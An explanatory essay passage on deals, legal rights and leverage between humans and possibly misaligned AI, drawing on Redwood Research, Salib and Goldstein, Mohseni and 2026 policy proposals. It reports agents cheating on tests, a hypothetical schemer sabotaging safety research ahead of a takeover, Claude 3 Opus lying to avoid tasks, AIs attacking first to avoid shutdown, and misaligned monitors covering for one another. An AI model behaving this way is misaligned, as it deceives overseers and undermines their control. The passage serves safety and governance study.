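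Honest agents sometimes discouraged others from cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one other agent cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. These agents stood to gain only a passing score on a programming problem. A superintelligence that could gain control of the world would have a much stronger reason to ignore a warning.

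## What can be agreed while humans still hold most of the power?

The agents that cheated in Vaid's experiments could not have taken over anything, and people could have switched them off. As long as that remains true of AI systems, people can offer them terms, pass laws about them and agree among themselves who will control them. People can enforce agreements made at this stage. The hard part is making an agreement that will still hold when they can no longer enforce it, or one that will have served its purpose by then.

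### Paying an AI to confess

AI safety researchers call a misaligned AI a *schemer* if it hides its aims and works against its developers when it thinks it can get away with it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such systems to cooperate. In its scenario, an AI does most of a company's programming but is too weak to seize control. The AI sabotages safety research without being noticed. Nine months later the company deploys a more capable successor, which eventually leads to a takeover. If the first AI had revealed that it was misaligned, the company might have been more careful with the second.

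An early scheming AI has few good alternatives to a deal with humans. Redwood Research is considering AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Newer models, perhaps with different goals, will soon replace them. An AI can't negotiate with a successor that doesn't exist yet, but people can already make the current AI an offer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early AI has a 1% chance of controlling the future and people have a 60% chance of keeping control. With the AI's help, people's chance would rise to 80%. They offer it 5% of all future resources if they succeed, and it thinks they are only 50% likely to keep their promise. The offer is worth 80% × 50% × 5% = 2% to the AI, twice the 1% it could expect without a deal. People can expect 76% of the resources even if they hand over the AI's share, up from 60%. But an AI with a 30% chance of taking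 control would want at least 75% of the resources if it trusted people equally little, and people would do better to refuse. *Dealmaking (AI)*, an overview of this research, therefore assumes that the AI has no decisive advantage over people.

The AI could sell, for example, a demonstration of an ability it had hidden, a list of security flaws or an end to its sabotage. People can check the first two fairly quickly but may not know for years whether the sabotage stopped. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore describes immediately verifiable evidence of misalignment as the most promising purchase. For other purchases, Redwood Research suggests keeping most of the payment in escrow, where a third party holds it until better tools can show whether the AI did what it agreed to.

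### Why an AI might doubt the offer

AI systems can't sue a company that refuses to pay them. Redwood Research suggests setting up a foundation whose trustees would represent the AIs' interests. The company would donate to it, and the AIs and the trustees would decide how to spend the money. The AIs would then mainly have to trust the trustees, although a government could still take the foundation's assets.

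The people making the offer may also lack the authority to make it. A company doesn't own 5% of the future, so it can't promise that to anyone, and a later generation might refuse to hand it over. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends payments that the AI can verify and people can't easily take back. Money in an AI's bank account doesn't qualify unless the AI can spend it immediately.

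An AI may not believe that the offer is real. Developers often test AI systems in invented situations, and they can implant false beliefs by training a system on fake documents. A developer who staged a convincing fake offer would get the confession without giving anything in return, and a capable AI would know this. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal for companies to mark genuine offers with a tag that they never attach to anything false, and to compensate AIs they have deceived in safety tests. Companies that stopped deceiving AIs altogether would lose many useful tests.

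The time for making deals may also be short. If AI improves fast enough, a company might go almost directly from controlling its systems without paying them to being unable to offer them enough. Redwood Research hopes that an AI would keep its promise because it gets paid only if people stay in control. That is a good reason while the AI has little chance of taking control by itself, but it weakens as that chance grows.

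### What happened when researchers offered deals

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried offering deals to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that sometimes lied to avoid tasks it objected to. Transformer reports that they let the model object openly and, in some cases, also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model accepted more than 75% of the time when offered a deal, and they donated $4,000. But the offer of money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to raise its objections with Fish, who works on AI welfare.

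Finlinson and West (2025), in *Making deals with AIs*, offered 14 models a share of $100 for evidence of their own misalignment, and asked each model five times. Only six of the 70 answers reported any, all from two of Google's Gemini models. The problems were minor, such as making things up or producing biased text on request. One of the models also called its desire for the reward a subtle form of scheming.

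Finlinson and West kept their promises by running a test for bias that one model had asked for and donating to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the other had named in three of its five answers. This begins a record that later AIs could check. It provides little evidence about whether deals uncover hidden aims, because nobody knew whether these models had any. *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, a funding proposal, would offer deals to models whose misbehaviour researchers already know about. If those models revealed more when offered a deal than when simply asked, that would be much better evidence.

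Rewards could also encourage the behaviour they are meant to uncover. Transformer gives the example of paying $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which an AI could earn by scheming and keeping the evidence. Developers may also retrain an AI that confesses or decide not to release it, so the payment has to make up for that loss.

### A right to trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go beyond individual deals and argue that the law should let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can.

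They begin with current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company that found its AI pursuing other goals would want to retrain it or switch it off, and the police and courts would take the company's side. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
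| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

A law against deleting AIs might help a little. In one version of the game, people make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it would rather obey than rebel. The AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. This arrangement is stable only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000, so the total must exceed 4,000. If an unopposed attack yields only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division is stable. The AI may also expect people to repeal the law when it suits them.

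The two sides also cannot rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if the AI broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce small contracts, such as one where an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking, so both do better by continuing to trade.

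This calculation treats later gains as worth as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. If there is one exchange a year and each side values next year's gain at 99% of this year's, trade is worth at most 300, however long it lasts. With 1,000 exchanges a year, it is worth up to 300,000. Peace therefore depends on how much the two sides trade compared with what an attacker could seize.

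Even when trade is valuable enough, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side should trade only if it expects the other to. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side. If the other side might attack at the outset, trading is better only when the chance that it will trade is above 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, that chance only has to be above about 17%. Salib and Goldstein think granting the AI rights could help by showing it that people intend to cooperate.

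They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less violence between them today. In an experiment, Israelis randomly assigned to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence supports the general idea, but in neither case could one group replace the other with machines.

### When rights could make an AI more dangerous

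Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, which could seriously harm humanity but would risk a lot by trying. They exclude any AI so powerful that it needs nothing from people and risks nothing by attacking them. Giving such an AI rights would make no difference. They expect AIs to remain below this level for a long time, because even a very capable AI could lose resources in a war and gain by leaving some work to people. Mohseni replies that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops depending on humans, and so does the law's protection.

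The rights could themselves speed this up. An AI could earn money, buy computing power, improve itself and attack once it was strong enough. Salib and Goldstein accept this danger, but they think rights would reduce the overall risk because, in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights will almost certainly attack. If that assumption is wrong, and people could have controlled the AI without giving it property, granting rights might make a manageable system dangerous.

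They would therefore combine rights with duties. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI to escape control, even if it had done no damage yet. An AI with property has something to lose, which makes fines possible. People could also prepare a way to shut down the production of advanced chips in an emergency. A shutdown would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people, so the prospect of one would make attacking less attractive to the AI.

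*How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly proposes "A-corps", legal entities through which AIs could hold assets. If an A-corp turned out to be misaligned, the authorities could confiscate its assets and dissolve it. The paper argues that misaligned AIs would try to acquire resources even without A-corps, in ways that are harder to see, and that A-corps which profit from trade would have their own reasons to stop rogue AIs.

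In Mohseni's model, misaligned AIs die out only if policing takes more from them, on average, than they save by giving people nothing. Suppose aligned AIs leave 10% of their resources to people, misaligned ones leave nothing, and AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. If inspectors catch 30% of the misaligned AIs and confiscate half of what those AIs have, misaligned AIs lose 15% on average and die out. If the inspectors confiscate only a quarter, the average loss is 7.5% and misaligned AIs spread.

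If the inspectors are AIs from the same population, the misaligned ones wouldn't report anyone. Policing then fails once more than a third of all AIs are misaligned, even if the penalty is half of an AI's resources. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

### Sharing power before anyone has won

Rival countries or companies also have to bargain with each other over advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a guaranteed 20% of the power appeals to them more than a 20% chance of all of it, but only until they know who will win.

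The chance to agree can shrink well before the race ends. Suppose two rivals each consider four times as much power only twice as good. A guaranteed 20% of the power is then about as good to them as a 45% chance of all of it. The table shows what happens as one side pulls ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Most the other side could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
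| 80% | 64% | 36% |
| 95% | 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 98% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

At every stage before the last, both sides would gain from some agreement, but the terms get much worse for the side that is behind. Overconfidence can still prevent a deal. If each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 64% of what is at stake, and no split can satisfy both.

The rivals also need a sharing arrangement that the winner can't easily undo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI systems available to many parties. This could stop one democracy from dominating the others. It would do less to reassure China, which would probably want to inspect American data centres, or to control something the United States needed. If both governments let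 in each other's inspectors while the race was still close, that would be a good sign that they meant to share.

Governments may have little time to work out such terms later. The paper predicts that AI will produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a government with only 24 hours to decide would have taken a much riskier course.

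### Proposals to slow AI down in 2026

Slower progress would give people more time to reach these agreements. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that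 an industry has shaped the rules to its own advantage.

The US government could enforce such a law on American companies, but other countries would need laws of their own. The wait would give evaluators time to find problems. It would protect people only if someone could then stop a company that hadn't fixed the problems.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an agreement among companies instead. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), companies would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each one only after showing their safeguards were adequate. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that this measure misses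 much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The companies face the same problem as the citizens in Weingast's model, who can defend a limit only if they agree on what counts as breaking it.

International commitments are weaker still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

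As of early December 2026, these efforts consist of requests, plans and voluntary promises. A stronger sign of success would be several competing companies holding back profitable models because a shared limit required it.

### Who would benefit from control of chips

Governments could enforce many of these agreements by controlling chips and electricity, since no AI can run without them. But in Mohseni's model, a supplier has this kind of leverage only if the AI can't get the same thing elsewhere.

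This matters for plans to spread the supply chain across countries. Suppose making advanced chips takes three steps, and a different country controls each. Any one country can stop production, so an AI that needs chips has to satisfy all three. If each country can do all three steps, the AI can buy from whichever asks for least, unless the countries agree on common terms and don't undercut each other. Duplicate factories make the supply safer from accidents and blockades, but they also make each country easier to replace.

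People who control no such input depend on those who do. Suppose 5% of the population controls the chips, and everyone's welfare was 100 before AI. If that group's welfare rises to 1,000 and everyone else's falls to 60, average welfare rises to 107, although 95% of people are worse off. Mohseni therefore treats control of computing as a question of who benefits as well as of safety, and compares the group in control to governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes. Such governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

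Everyone else would have to secure a share of the income from AI while the chip owners still need their work, taxes or votes. A law could, for instance, give every citizen part of that income, and courts could enforce it for as long as the owners had to obey them. But once an AI could make its own chips and electricity, the owners would lose their leverage too, and might have no income left to share.
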